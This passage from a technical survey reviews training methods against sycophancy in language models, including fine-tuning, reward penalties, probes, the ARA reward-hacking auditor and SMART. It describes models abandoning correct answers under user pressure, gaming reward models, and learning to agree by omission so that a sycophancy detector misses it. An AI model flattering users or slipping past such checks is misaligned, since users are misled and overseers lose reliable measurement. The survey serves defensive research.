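| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
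| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

A model sometimes picks the user's wrong option even when the user hasn't influenced it, so the first number would be below 100% even for a model that completely ignored the user. Subtracting that number from 100% therefore doesn't give the rate at which the model yields to the user.

Both versions worked about equally well on the Gemma models, but on Gemini only the output version produced a clear gain. The output version is also easier to apply, since it is ordinary fine-tuning and needs no access to activations during training. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to produce the clean activations itself, it avoided the user's suggestion only 64% of the time, compared with 86% when they copied those activations directly into the model as it read the biased prompt.

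The last column shows how reusing old data can harm a model. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on target answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered its accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues do not determine whether the quality of the answers or their unfamiliar style caused the damage. The age gap between the models seems to matter, because in a parallel experiment on harmful requests, targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash gave accuracy only half a point lower than fresh targets did.

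Using the model's own answers also makes Wei and colleagues' filter less important. When the model can't answer a question correctly, a dataset label is an effectively arbitrary target, but the model can still learn to reproduce its own response to the clean prompt. However, the method preserves whatever the model does on clean prompts, so an assistant that praises every poem, whoever wrote it, would learn to keep doing so. Irpan and colleagues also warn that the model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt. For factual questions, the model's own answers seem a sensible default if its accuracy on neutral prompts is high. If that accuracy is low, verified labels are safer, provided the filter removes the claims that the model cannot evaluate.

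### How often the user should be right

Pressure-Tune, from *Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), uses 11,190 dialogues built from school science questions. In every dialogue, the assistant answers correctly, the user objects and proposes a wrong option, and the target response explains why the user is mistaken before repeating the original answer. A stronger model, told which option was correct, wrote these explanations.

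The table shows percentages before and after training. The yielding rate here counts only cases where the model adopted the user's wrong option. The last column shows accuracy when the question itself includes the wrong opinion.

| Model | Yielding rate | Neutral accuracy | Accuracy with wrong opinion in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.1 → 12.5 | 81.2 → 82.3 | 63.1 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.3 → 41.7 | 89.8 → 89.6 | 53.5 → 58.5 |
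| Qwen3 4B | 45.1 → 1.0 | 85.2 → 85.2 | 68.7 → 73.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.2 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 76.2 | 22.5 → 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 → 12.0 | 80.3 → 76.8 | 4.9 → 44.6 |

The yielding rates fell sharply, and neutral accuracy hardly changed except in Llama 3.1. But most of the models had learned mainly to resist one kind of pressure. Qwen3 4B almost never gave in to an objection raised after its answer, yet a wrong opinion in the question still lowered its accuracy by about 12 points. Training data should therefore include both kinds of pressure.

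Zhang and colleagues claim that their method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, but they don't test this. The user proposes a wrong option in every training dialogue and every test. When the model's first answer is wrong, the simulated user suggests a different wrong answer, and a model that keeps its own mistake counts as having resisted. A model that had learned that objecting users are always wrong would get a perfect score. The explanations may increase the risk that the model rejects valid corrections, because they teach it to argue for an answer it has already given, which is useful only when that answer is right.

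For true/false claims, the natural starting point is to make the user right in half of the examples, so that the opinion carries no information about the answer. With $k$ options and a suggestion drawn at random, the corresponding share is $1/k$. In a four-option test, a user who is right in half of the examples is right twice as often as chance, so the model would learn to give the suggestion some weight. A developer may want this, because real users often know something about their subject. If the user is never right, the model could learn to treat an opinion as evidence against the answer it supports. Half is a neutral default for true/false claims, not a measured optimum, so the developer should check for overcorrection on held-out questions.

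Training dialogues in which the user challenges the model's answer need a different kind of balance, with some first answers correct and others wrong. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the same challenge in every dialogue ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). If the model's first answer was correct, the target response kept it. If the first answer was wrong, the target response was an apology and a correction. The challenge therefore doesn't indicate whether the answer should change, so the model has to reconsider the question. This gives it some practice in correcting itself, but not in using new evidence from a user.

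### Which weights to train

Chen and colleagues mainly proposed pinpoint tuning, which trains only the attention heads that contribute most to caving in. To find these heads, they ran the model on a dialogue in which the user doubts its answer, and recorded how strongly it favoured "Apologies" over "Yes" as its first word. They ran it again on a nearly identical dialogue in which the user accepts the answer. Then they repeated the first run, replacing a single head's output with its output from the second. The more this reduced the model's preference for apologising, the more that head mattered.

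Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. When Chen and colleagues switched off the most influential ones in Llama-2-13B, one after another, the share of challenges after which the model apologized fell from 100% to 18%. They trained only the top 64 heads in this model, which contain 168 million of its 13 billion parameters. The table compares this with other ways of training on the same data. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA contains questions that take several steps of reasoning.

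| Llama-2-13B, per cent | Yielding rate | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 33.9 | 64.2 |
| All weights | 15.9 | 25.3 | 60.9 |
| 64 selected heads | 13.3 | 35.5 | 65.3 |
| LoRA | 20.3 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 13.8 | 36.9 | 66.7 |

Training all the weights made the model worse at mathematics, and in Mistral-7B it cut StrategyQA accuracy from 65.8% to 8.2%. Pinpoint tuning avoided both losses, but in Llama-2-13B so did ordinary LoRA, which doesn't require finding the attention heads responsible for sycophancy. Wei and colleagues saw no such losses from full fine-tuning when they mixed in instruction data, which Chen and colleagues don't mention doing.

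The choice of heads helped, though less than the name "pinpoint tuning" suggests. Tuning 64 randomly chosen heads still lowered the yielding rate to about 26%, averaged over five attempts. Accuracy across all questions after the challenge was 45.9% with random heads and 47.6% with the selected ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from training a small part of the model on suitable data. The benefit carried over only slightly to Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, where the pinpoint-tuned model matched the user's view 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.5% before tuning.

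Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, pinpoint tuning reduced SmolLM3-3B's sycophancy score to 3% under the prompt used in training. Under a different prompt, the score was 19% and neutral accuracy was 15 points lower than before training. Zhang and colleagues found that pinpoint tuning lowered Qwen2.5 3B's yielding rate from 68.1% to 41.8% but left Qwen2.5 7B's at nearly 100%. They were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully. But in the same comparison, training all the weights cut Qwen2.5 3B's neutral accuracy from 81.2% to 49.3%, which supports Chen and colleagues' warning about full fine-tuning.

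Training on bad answers can harm a model even when only some of its weights are trained. Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks in all their experiments, and Gemini still lost 24 points of accuracy when it learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. For most teams, LoRA on well-chosen examples is the best place to start. Searching for the attention heads responsible for sycophancy is worthwhile only if training them works better than both plain LoRA and training randomly chosen heads, when tested on prompts not used in training.

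## Penalising agreement in the reward

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model target answers to copy. Reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each response it writes, and a score that slightly favours agreement can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens and what deduction from the reward would prevent it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

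### When training amplifies agreement

The reinforcement learning objective given earlier, in which $\beta$ is the price of drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this coefficient, so they multiply where this formula divides.) Ideal training therefore takes the responses that the starting model would already give and makes the high-scoring ones more common.

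Suppose that 30% of the starting model's responses to a false claim agree with the user. The reward model gives each of these a bonus equal to $\beta$ and otherwise scores all responses alike. An agreeing response then gets a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and a correction gets a weight of 1, so the share of agreement becomes

$$\frac{0.30\,e}{0.30\,e + 0.70} \approx 0.54$$

Halving $\beta$ while keeping the bonus the same raises the share of agreeing answers to 76%. At the original $\beta$, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing only 2.7% of the time. The bonus therefore adds few percentage points of agreement when the starting model almost always answers correctly, whatever the user thinks.

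Real scores vary between responses. Let $m_1(x)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, and $m_0(x)$ the same average over its corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a false claim if and only if $m_1(x) > m_0(x)$. When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, this condition amounts to agreeing responses having a higher average reward than corrections.

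Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing responses score −1 and the tenth scores 3, so agreement averages −0.6. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is about 2.34 and $m_0$ is 1, so the share of agreement rises from 30% to 50% despite its lower average score. At $\beta = 10$, it would fall to 29%. Picking the best of $N$ responses has a similar effect, and a larger $N$ gives more influence to the top scores. A developer who compares only average rewards can therefore miss the rise in agreement.

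### Where the bonus comes from

A reward model can learn to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between the two. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it, the average reward gap has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. If it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the reward model will favour correction. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bonus for agreement is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the misconception, but they haven't tested this.

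*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets of human judgments. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

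These gaps are modest, and some of the preference is for agreement with users who were right. The collections differed most on claims that needed correcting. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even a preference for warranted agreement is somewhat risky, because a reward model could learn from it to reward agreement in general.

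Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a wrong suggestion from the user, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the model was told which kind of response to write, these scores may not match those of responses it would give without that instruction. However, they also predicted the effect of picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses from an ordinary assistant. As $N$ grew, agreement increased on the questions where the reward models favoured it and decreased on the others.

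### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the policy closest to the ordinary result of training that agrees with a false claim no more often than the starting model does. To obtain it, the developer deducts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda^*(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

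$A(x,y)$ is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example above, $m_1/m_0 = e$, so the penalty is $\beta$, which cancels the bonus and keeps the share of agreement at 30%. In the example with a few very high scores, a penalty of 0.85 also restores the share to 30%, but the high-scoring responses now make up 86% of the agreeing ones, up from 10% at the start.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single $\lambda$ for all false claims. This version keeps agreement at its starting level on average, but agreement can still rise or fall on individual prompts.

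Neither version reduces agreement below the starting level, so a developer who wants that has to deduct more. In the simple example, lowering agreement from 30% to 15% takes a further deduction of $0.89\beta$, and the result is no longer the smallest possible change to ordinary training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so it's unknown whether its precision preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder deduction would.

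The formula also assumes a detector that can tell whether the response agrees and whether the user is wrong. Many detectors do only the first. Suppose that a developer deducts $2\beta$ for all agreement, and that agreement earns the same bonus of $\beta$ whether or not the user is right. Agreement with false claims falls from 30% to 14%. But if the starting model agreed with 90% of correct claims, it now agrees with only 77% of them. With a detector that fired only on agreement with false claims, that rate would have risen to 96%. A test in which the user is always wrong would show the improvement but miss this overcorrection.

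### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built a detector from the reward model's own activations. As the reward model reads a response, a linear probe turns its activations at one layer into a sycophancy score $S$, which is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The corrected reward for a prompt and response $t$ is

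$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda S(t)$$

They trained the probe on four-fifths of only 398 labelled examples. Their first dataset had opinion questions, and siding with the user always counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on that dataset alone penalised any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added film-review questions in the style of Wei and colleagues, labelling a response as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong. The other two datasets contained open-ended questions and comments on poems. At the sixteenth layer, the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, which were not in its training data.

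The main experiment used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences. Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same poem, which kept the original reward dominant. They had OpenChat-3.5, an open assistant, write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and, for each poem, picked the comment with the highest corrected reward, without training any model against the penalty.

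They measured the gap between how often a comment became more positive when the user liked the poem and how often it did when the user disliked it. An assistant unaffected by the user's opinion would score about zero. Starling-LM, a related assistant that had been through reinforcement learning, scored 63 points (70% minus 7%). As the number of candidate comments grew, the gap widened when they used UltraRM's original reward to choose the comment and narrowed when they used the corrected reward. They published the size of these changes only as curves.

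They repeated the experiment on 100 poems with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained entirely on synthetic preferences. Here the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. A reward model doesn't necessarily favour sycophantic feedback, so it's worth measuring its preference before correcting it.

Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the chosen comments were good, and they leave the trade-off between control and performance to future work. Blandness is a particular concern because their poem dataset labelled neutral feedback as non-sycophantic. The gap could narrow because the assistant's comments reflected each poem's merits, or because they no longer expressed much judgment. Telling these apart would require some poems of known quality, or a reader to rate how useful the comments were.

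### Penalties from a second model

A language model can also act as the detector by reading the response itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a grader to measure sycophancy, and a fair penalty requires a similar design. The grader first classifies the user's claim as valid, false, unsupported, contested, or a matter of values or personal experience. It then rates the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the response only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

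The grader matched expert judgments on 92.9% of 99 held-out cases. That's good for measurement but could still produce many unfair penalties. If one response in ten is sycophantic and the grader misjudges 7% of both sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, about 40% of the responses it flags will not be sycophantic.

A judge can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated search to find 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They wrote pairs of grading rubrics, one emphasising a value and the other suppressing it, and used them to train Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores responses relative to others for the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those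 that suppressed them. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a rubric that rewards support should state that correcting a false claim can be supportive.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a separate network, the Auditor, to set the penalty. It reads the reward model's activations for a response and estimates the probability $a$ that the response earned its score honestly. The assistant then receives

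$$R_{\mathrm{gated}} = R \cdot a^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy. A response that the Auditor trusts keeps its reward, and one that it distrusts loses most of it. Anyone copying this needs to keep the rewards positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method, ARA, on Llama-2-7B with a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Their sycophancy rate measures whether the model keeps correct answers when the user disagrees.

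| Training | Sycophancy, per cent | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.2 | 41.3 |
| Plain PPO | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58.3 | 68.2 |
| PPO with several reward models averaged | 52.8 | 64.6 |
| ARA | 38.4 | 77.2 |

ARA kept the whole gain in helpfulness while nearly eliminating the rise in sycophancy. Since most developers already use a KL penalty, 58.3% is a more realistic baseline than 72.4%. Neither column measures whether the model still accepts good corrections.

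The Auditor learned to distinguish responses that people had preferred from responses by a second model, the Hacker, trained to earn high rewards by exploiting the reward model, so it doesn't detect agreement specifically. An Auditor trained only against needlessly long answers reduced sycophancy to 42.1%, almost as low as one trained against sycophancy. Because the Auditor's examples of honest responses are the ones people preferred, it is unlikely to flag any unwarranted agreement in them. ARA may therefore be better at stopping training from adding sycophancy than at removing sycophancy that people already reward.

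### How a model can learn to satisfy the detector

A model trained against a detector can lower its penalty by agreeing less or by agreeing in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their views and that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several subtle forms of endorsement, such as omitting a relevant concern and presenting a false balance.

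The simple example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose the 30% of responses that agree consist of 25% that agree openly and 5% that agree by omission. Both kinds earn the bonus, but the detector catches only open agreement, so the penalty cancels the bonus only for that kind. After training, open agreement falls to 23% and agreement by omission rises to 13%. The developer sees a small improvement in the detector's results, although total agreement has risen from 30% to 36%.

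Papadatos and Freedman's experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because choosing the best of 32 responses can exploit a weakness only if one of those responses happens to exploit it. Reinforcement learning can make such responses common and then build on them. A probe on a frozen reward model has one advantage over a probe on the assistant's own activations, because training the assistant can affect the reward model's activations only by changing the text it reads. Even so, Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

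ARA prepares for evasion by training the Hacker to avoid detection as well as earn rewards, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's successes. The incentive to avoid detection seems to reduce sycophancy. In the paper's sensitivity tests, the final sycophancy rate was 36.4% with the standard settings, 43.0% when the Hacker had much less of this incentive, and 34.9% when the incentive was doubled. Doubling it also cut helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9. The Auditor no longer changes once the assistant's own training begins, so a long enough run could still expose gaps that the Hacker missed.

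Such problems can also appear late in training. Under plain PPO, the reward rose throughout, but factual accuracy began to fall after about 4,000 steps, as judged by GPT-4 with access to the correct answers. A short trial run would have missed this decline, so developers need to keep checking the model with an independent grader throughout training.

### Which training stage produces the agreement

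All of these penalties act during reward-based training. Yang and colleagues argue that most of the sycophantic agreement is already present before that stage. The table gives their scores, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and for the finished model.

| Model | Abandons correct answers | Agrees with stated opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 |
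| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning usually brought the largest rise in social sycophancy. Its effect on abandoning correct answers is less clear. All three models scored lower on this after supervised fine-tuning than in their raw form. But SmolLM3 had first gone through an intermediate stage of training on selected data, which left its score at 24.5%, and supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled that score.

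Preference training raised only four of the nine scores. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' result, which implies that scores can rise or fall depending on what the reward favours. The three models are also small, and their developers used DPO or a similar method at this stage, without a separate reward model. Training against a reward model can have a much larger effect, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where plain PPO produced the doubling. OpenAI also blamed overweighted user feedback for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

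Yang and colleagues make a second argument from the training data. They measured how strongly examples from each training stage activated a sycophancy direction in the finished models. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning.

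This second argument is weaker than the benchmark results. Many of the high-scoring examples feature invented personas and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure warmth of tone. Counting examples also assumes that each has a similar effect at both stages, and results from Blank and colleagues cast doubt on this. When they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred responses from its preference data, its tendency to give way under pressure rose by less than half as much as it did under DPO. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO. None of the preference pairs shows an assistant caving in, so a search for sycophantic examples could miss data that makes a model sycophantic.

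Cancelling the bonus would remove only the agreement that preference training adds. In the benchmark results, preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement with stated opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%. If these averages applied to every question, a penalty of about $0.72\beta$ would have prevented the rise. Reaching 50%, where the model sides with the user half the time, would take another $1.72\beta$. Most of the penalty would then counteract habits from earlier training, and the larger penalty would put more pressure on the detector. It would be safer for developers to reduce those habits in the fine-tuning data first and use the penalty to keep them from returning.

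A penalty applied only during preference training would also have missed the largest late change in the table. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final training stage, which used rewards that a program could check. Blank and colleagues found no comparable rise in its tendency to abandon correct answers at that stage, so a developer who tested only factual questions could easily have overlooked the increase in agreement with opinions.

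## Preference pairs and reinforcement learning with other rewards

A penalty on agreement works only as well as the detector it relies on. Developers don't need a detector if they write preference pairs in which they already know which response is better. They can also replace the usual reward with one based on how the model reasons or how its answers compare with each other.

### Preference pairs against sycophancy

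Blank and colleagues found that training on ordinary preference pairs made OLMo 3 more likely to give in under pressure, but pairs written to reduce sycophancy can have the opposite effect. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built such pairs from 1,000 questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. Pandey turned each question into two prompts in which the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?"

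| User's answer | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Disagrees and corrects the user | Agrees |
| Right | Agrees | Disagrees |

The second row is there to stop the model from learning to disagree with everyone. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

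where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Before training, $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the model simply learns to disagree more, which gives it a margin of 1 on the wrong-opinion pairs and −1 on the right-opinion pairs. The losses are then 0.31 and 1.31, and their average of 0.81 is worse than before. Had the data contained only wrong-opinion pairs, the same habit would have cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

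Pandey trained LoRA adapters for two models, with each run taking 30 to 60 minutes on a single GPU. Mistral-7B went from endorsing 28% of wrong opinions to 2%, and Gemma 2 2B from 52% to 28%. The held-out set has only 50 questions, so if these rates come from it, Mistral's 2% is one answer. Gemma may have improved less because it knew fewer of the answers, as Pandey's procedure, unlike Wei and colleagues', doesn't filter out questions the model can't answer.

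These figures don't show whether the trained models still agreed with users who were right. The balanced pairs should encourage that, but Pandey doesn't report how often it happened. The pairs also contain no evidence from users, so models can't learn from them when evidence should change their answers, which Ma and colleagues tested directly for DPO.

The experiment included placebo copies of both models, trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps but with the preferred and rejected responses shuffled at random. Pandey used these copies only to study the models' activations and doesn't report how often they endorsed wrong opinions, so it's unclear how much of the fall in sycophancy came from the preferences themselves. A repeat of the experiment could test this by running the behavioural test on the placebo copies too.

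### The internal signal after training

Pandey trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts where the user is wrong from those where the user is right, then tested it on plain true and false statements. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
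| Mistral-7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes after DPO are within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. The models' internal signal that a claim is wrong thus barely changed, although Mistral had nearly stopped endorsing wrong claims. Pandey concludes that training masks the mechanism behind sycophancy without removing it.

That conclusion needs some care, because a model has to recognise a false claim to correct it. In the original Gemma model, silencing the 13 attention heads that carried most of this signal raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy at about 70%. The signal seems to help the model resist sycophancy, so a good intervention should preserve it. A probe of this kind is also a poor test of whether training worked, because it detects that the user is wrong and its readings hardly change when the model stops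 agreeing.

A comparison of two Llama models with the same base weights provides better evidence of fragility. Sycophancy was 39% in Llama 3.1 70B and 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, which had newer post-training. When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the activations, sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. Someone with access to the weights could therefore undo much of the improvement. Whether a user could do so with an unusual prompt or a long conversation remains untested.

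### Rewarding progress in reasoning

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, which trains a model on the reasoning steps that lead to its answers. SMART starts with a tree search. At each point in the reasoning, the search selects the most likely next tokens until their combined probability exceeds 90%, and the model writes one reasoning step from each. The search branches more where the model is uncertain, because the probability is spread over more tokens.

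Each step earns a progress reward equal to the fall in uncertainty about the answer. Writing $H_t$ for the entropy of the model's distribution over answers after step $t$ of its reasoning, the reward for that step is

$$p_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

If a step moves the model from 50:50 between two answers to 90:10, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and the step receives a reward of 0.53. The reward is the same if the model puts the 90% on the user's wrong answer. A separate reward of 1 for a correct final answer has to distinguish the two cases, and this requires an answer key. In the second stage, the model is trained by reinforcement learning on the recorded paths and both rewards.

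Each cell in the table gives accuracy, in per cent, under two kinds of pressure. The first number is for a challenge after the model's answer, and the second is for a wrong claim in the question.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no pressure | 55.6 / 48.9 | 51.9 / 48.4 | 57.8 / 56.7 |
| Untrained, under pressure | 12.4 / 6.8 | 18.3 / 8.1 | 13.2 / 11.5 |
| GRPO, rewarding final answers only | 36.6 / 28.0 | 30.8 / 31.4 | 45.2 / 37.0 |
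| Supervised fine-tuning on SMART's paths | 32.2 / 22.7 | 37.5 / 28.5 | 39.4 / 32.8 |
| SMART | 51.6 / 48.4 | 50.2 / 42.6 | 59.6 / 50.3 |

SMART recovered most of the accuracy that the models had lost under pressure. One figure is doubtful, because the printed gain for Llama 2 with a wrong claim fits a score of 38.4, not 48.4. Supervised fine-tuning on the same paths recovered much less, so the reinforcement learning stage seems to matter. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge fell slightly, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, in the two models tested.

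The gains carried over only partly to new forms of pressure. Llama 2 scored 31.6% on challenges after training only on wrong claims in the question, compared with 51.6% after training on challenges. It scored 38.9% on a reworded challenge. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* reconstructed SMART for a comparison and got weaker results. Its version lowered SmolLM3-3B's sycophancy score only from 23% to 17%, though it differed from the original in several ways.

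### Does SMART still accept correct suggestions?

Beigi and colleagues also collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a neutral question incorrectly. They added a user message tentatively suggesting the correct answer ("I think the answer is … I am not sure") and counted how often the model accepted it.

| Accepts the correct suggestion, per cent | Prompt to think step by step | Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | GRPO | SMART |
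|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 72.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.9 | 27.4 | 35.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 79.6 |

The test does not include an untreated model, so the closest substitute is models prompted to think step by step, which requires no training. These models accepted most correct suggestions, but their accuracy was only 4% to 9% when the question contained a wrong claim, so they were probably following the user. Models trained with SMART accepted about as many correct suggestions and were far more accurate when the user was wrong. This comparison is the best evidence that SMART made the models more selective about which suggestions they accept.

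The user in this test gives no evidence, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the model updates on evidence, and a model that accepted every suggestion would score 100%. The test lacks a condition in which the same tentative message suggests a wrong answer to the same 1,000 questions. If SMART accepted 70% of those suggestions too, its high acceptance rate would reflect deference to polite users.

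The low scores for fine-tuning suggest that training on one-sided data is risky, but they may not apply to Wei and colleagues' original method. Beigi and colleagues say their baseline trains the model to disagree with incorrect prompts, whereas the users in Wei and colleagues' data were right about half the time.

### A reward that needs no answer key

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* mainly proposes scoring a model's answers against each other. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec devised in 2004 for surveys with no answer key. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. The idea is that someone who sincerely holds a view can count their own opinion as extra evidence that the view is common, so they should expect other people to underestimate how common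 it is.

In the language-model version, the respondents are 64 responses that the model writes to the same true/false question, always with a user pressing a view. Let $x_i$ be 1 if response $i$ answers "true" and 0 if it answers "false", and let $y_i$ be its prediction of the share answering "true". Write $\bar x$ for the actual share, and $\bar y$ and $\bar y'$ for the geometric means of $y_i$ and $1-y_i$. The reward is

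$$r_i = \underbrace{x_i \ln\frac{\bar x}{\bar y} + (1-x_i)\ln\frac{1-\bar x}{\bar y'}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\bar x \ln\frac{y_i}{\bar x} + (1-\bar x)\ln\frac{1-y_i}{1-\bar x}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

In an invented example, the correct answer to a question is "true", but the user insists on "false". Three of four responses answer "true" and predict that 60% will do so. The fourth agrees with the user and predicts that 40% will answer "true". Then $\bar x = 0.75$, $\bar y \approx 0.54$ and $\bar y' \approx 0.44$.

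| Response | Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | True | ln(0.75/0.54) = 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| The fourth | False | ln(0.25/0.44) = −0.57 | −0.25 | −0.82 |

The rewards sum to zero apart from rounding. GRPO makes responses with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely, so training moves the model away from the user's answer.

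The result depends on the predictions. Suppose that three of the four responses follow the user while all four predict 60% for "true". The user's answer is then more common than predicted and earns 0.38, while the correct answer earns −1.13. The researchers prove that honest answers earn more on average in large groups, but only if the predictions are well calibrated. They therefore expected sycophancy to rise at first, while the predictions adjusted. It did in four of the five runs that used only this reward or a reweighted version of it. If every response gives the user's answer and predicts it with certainty, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing.

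### Results and failed variants

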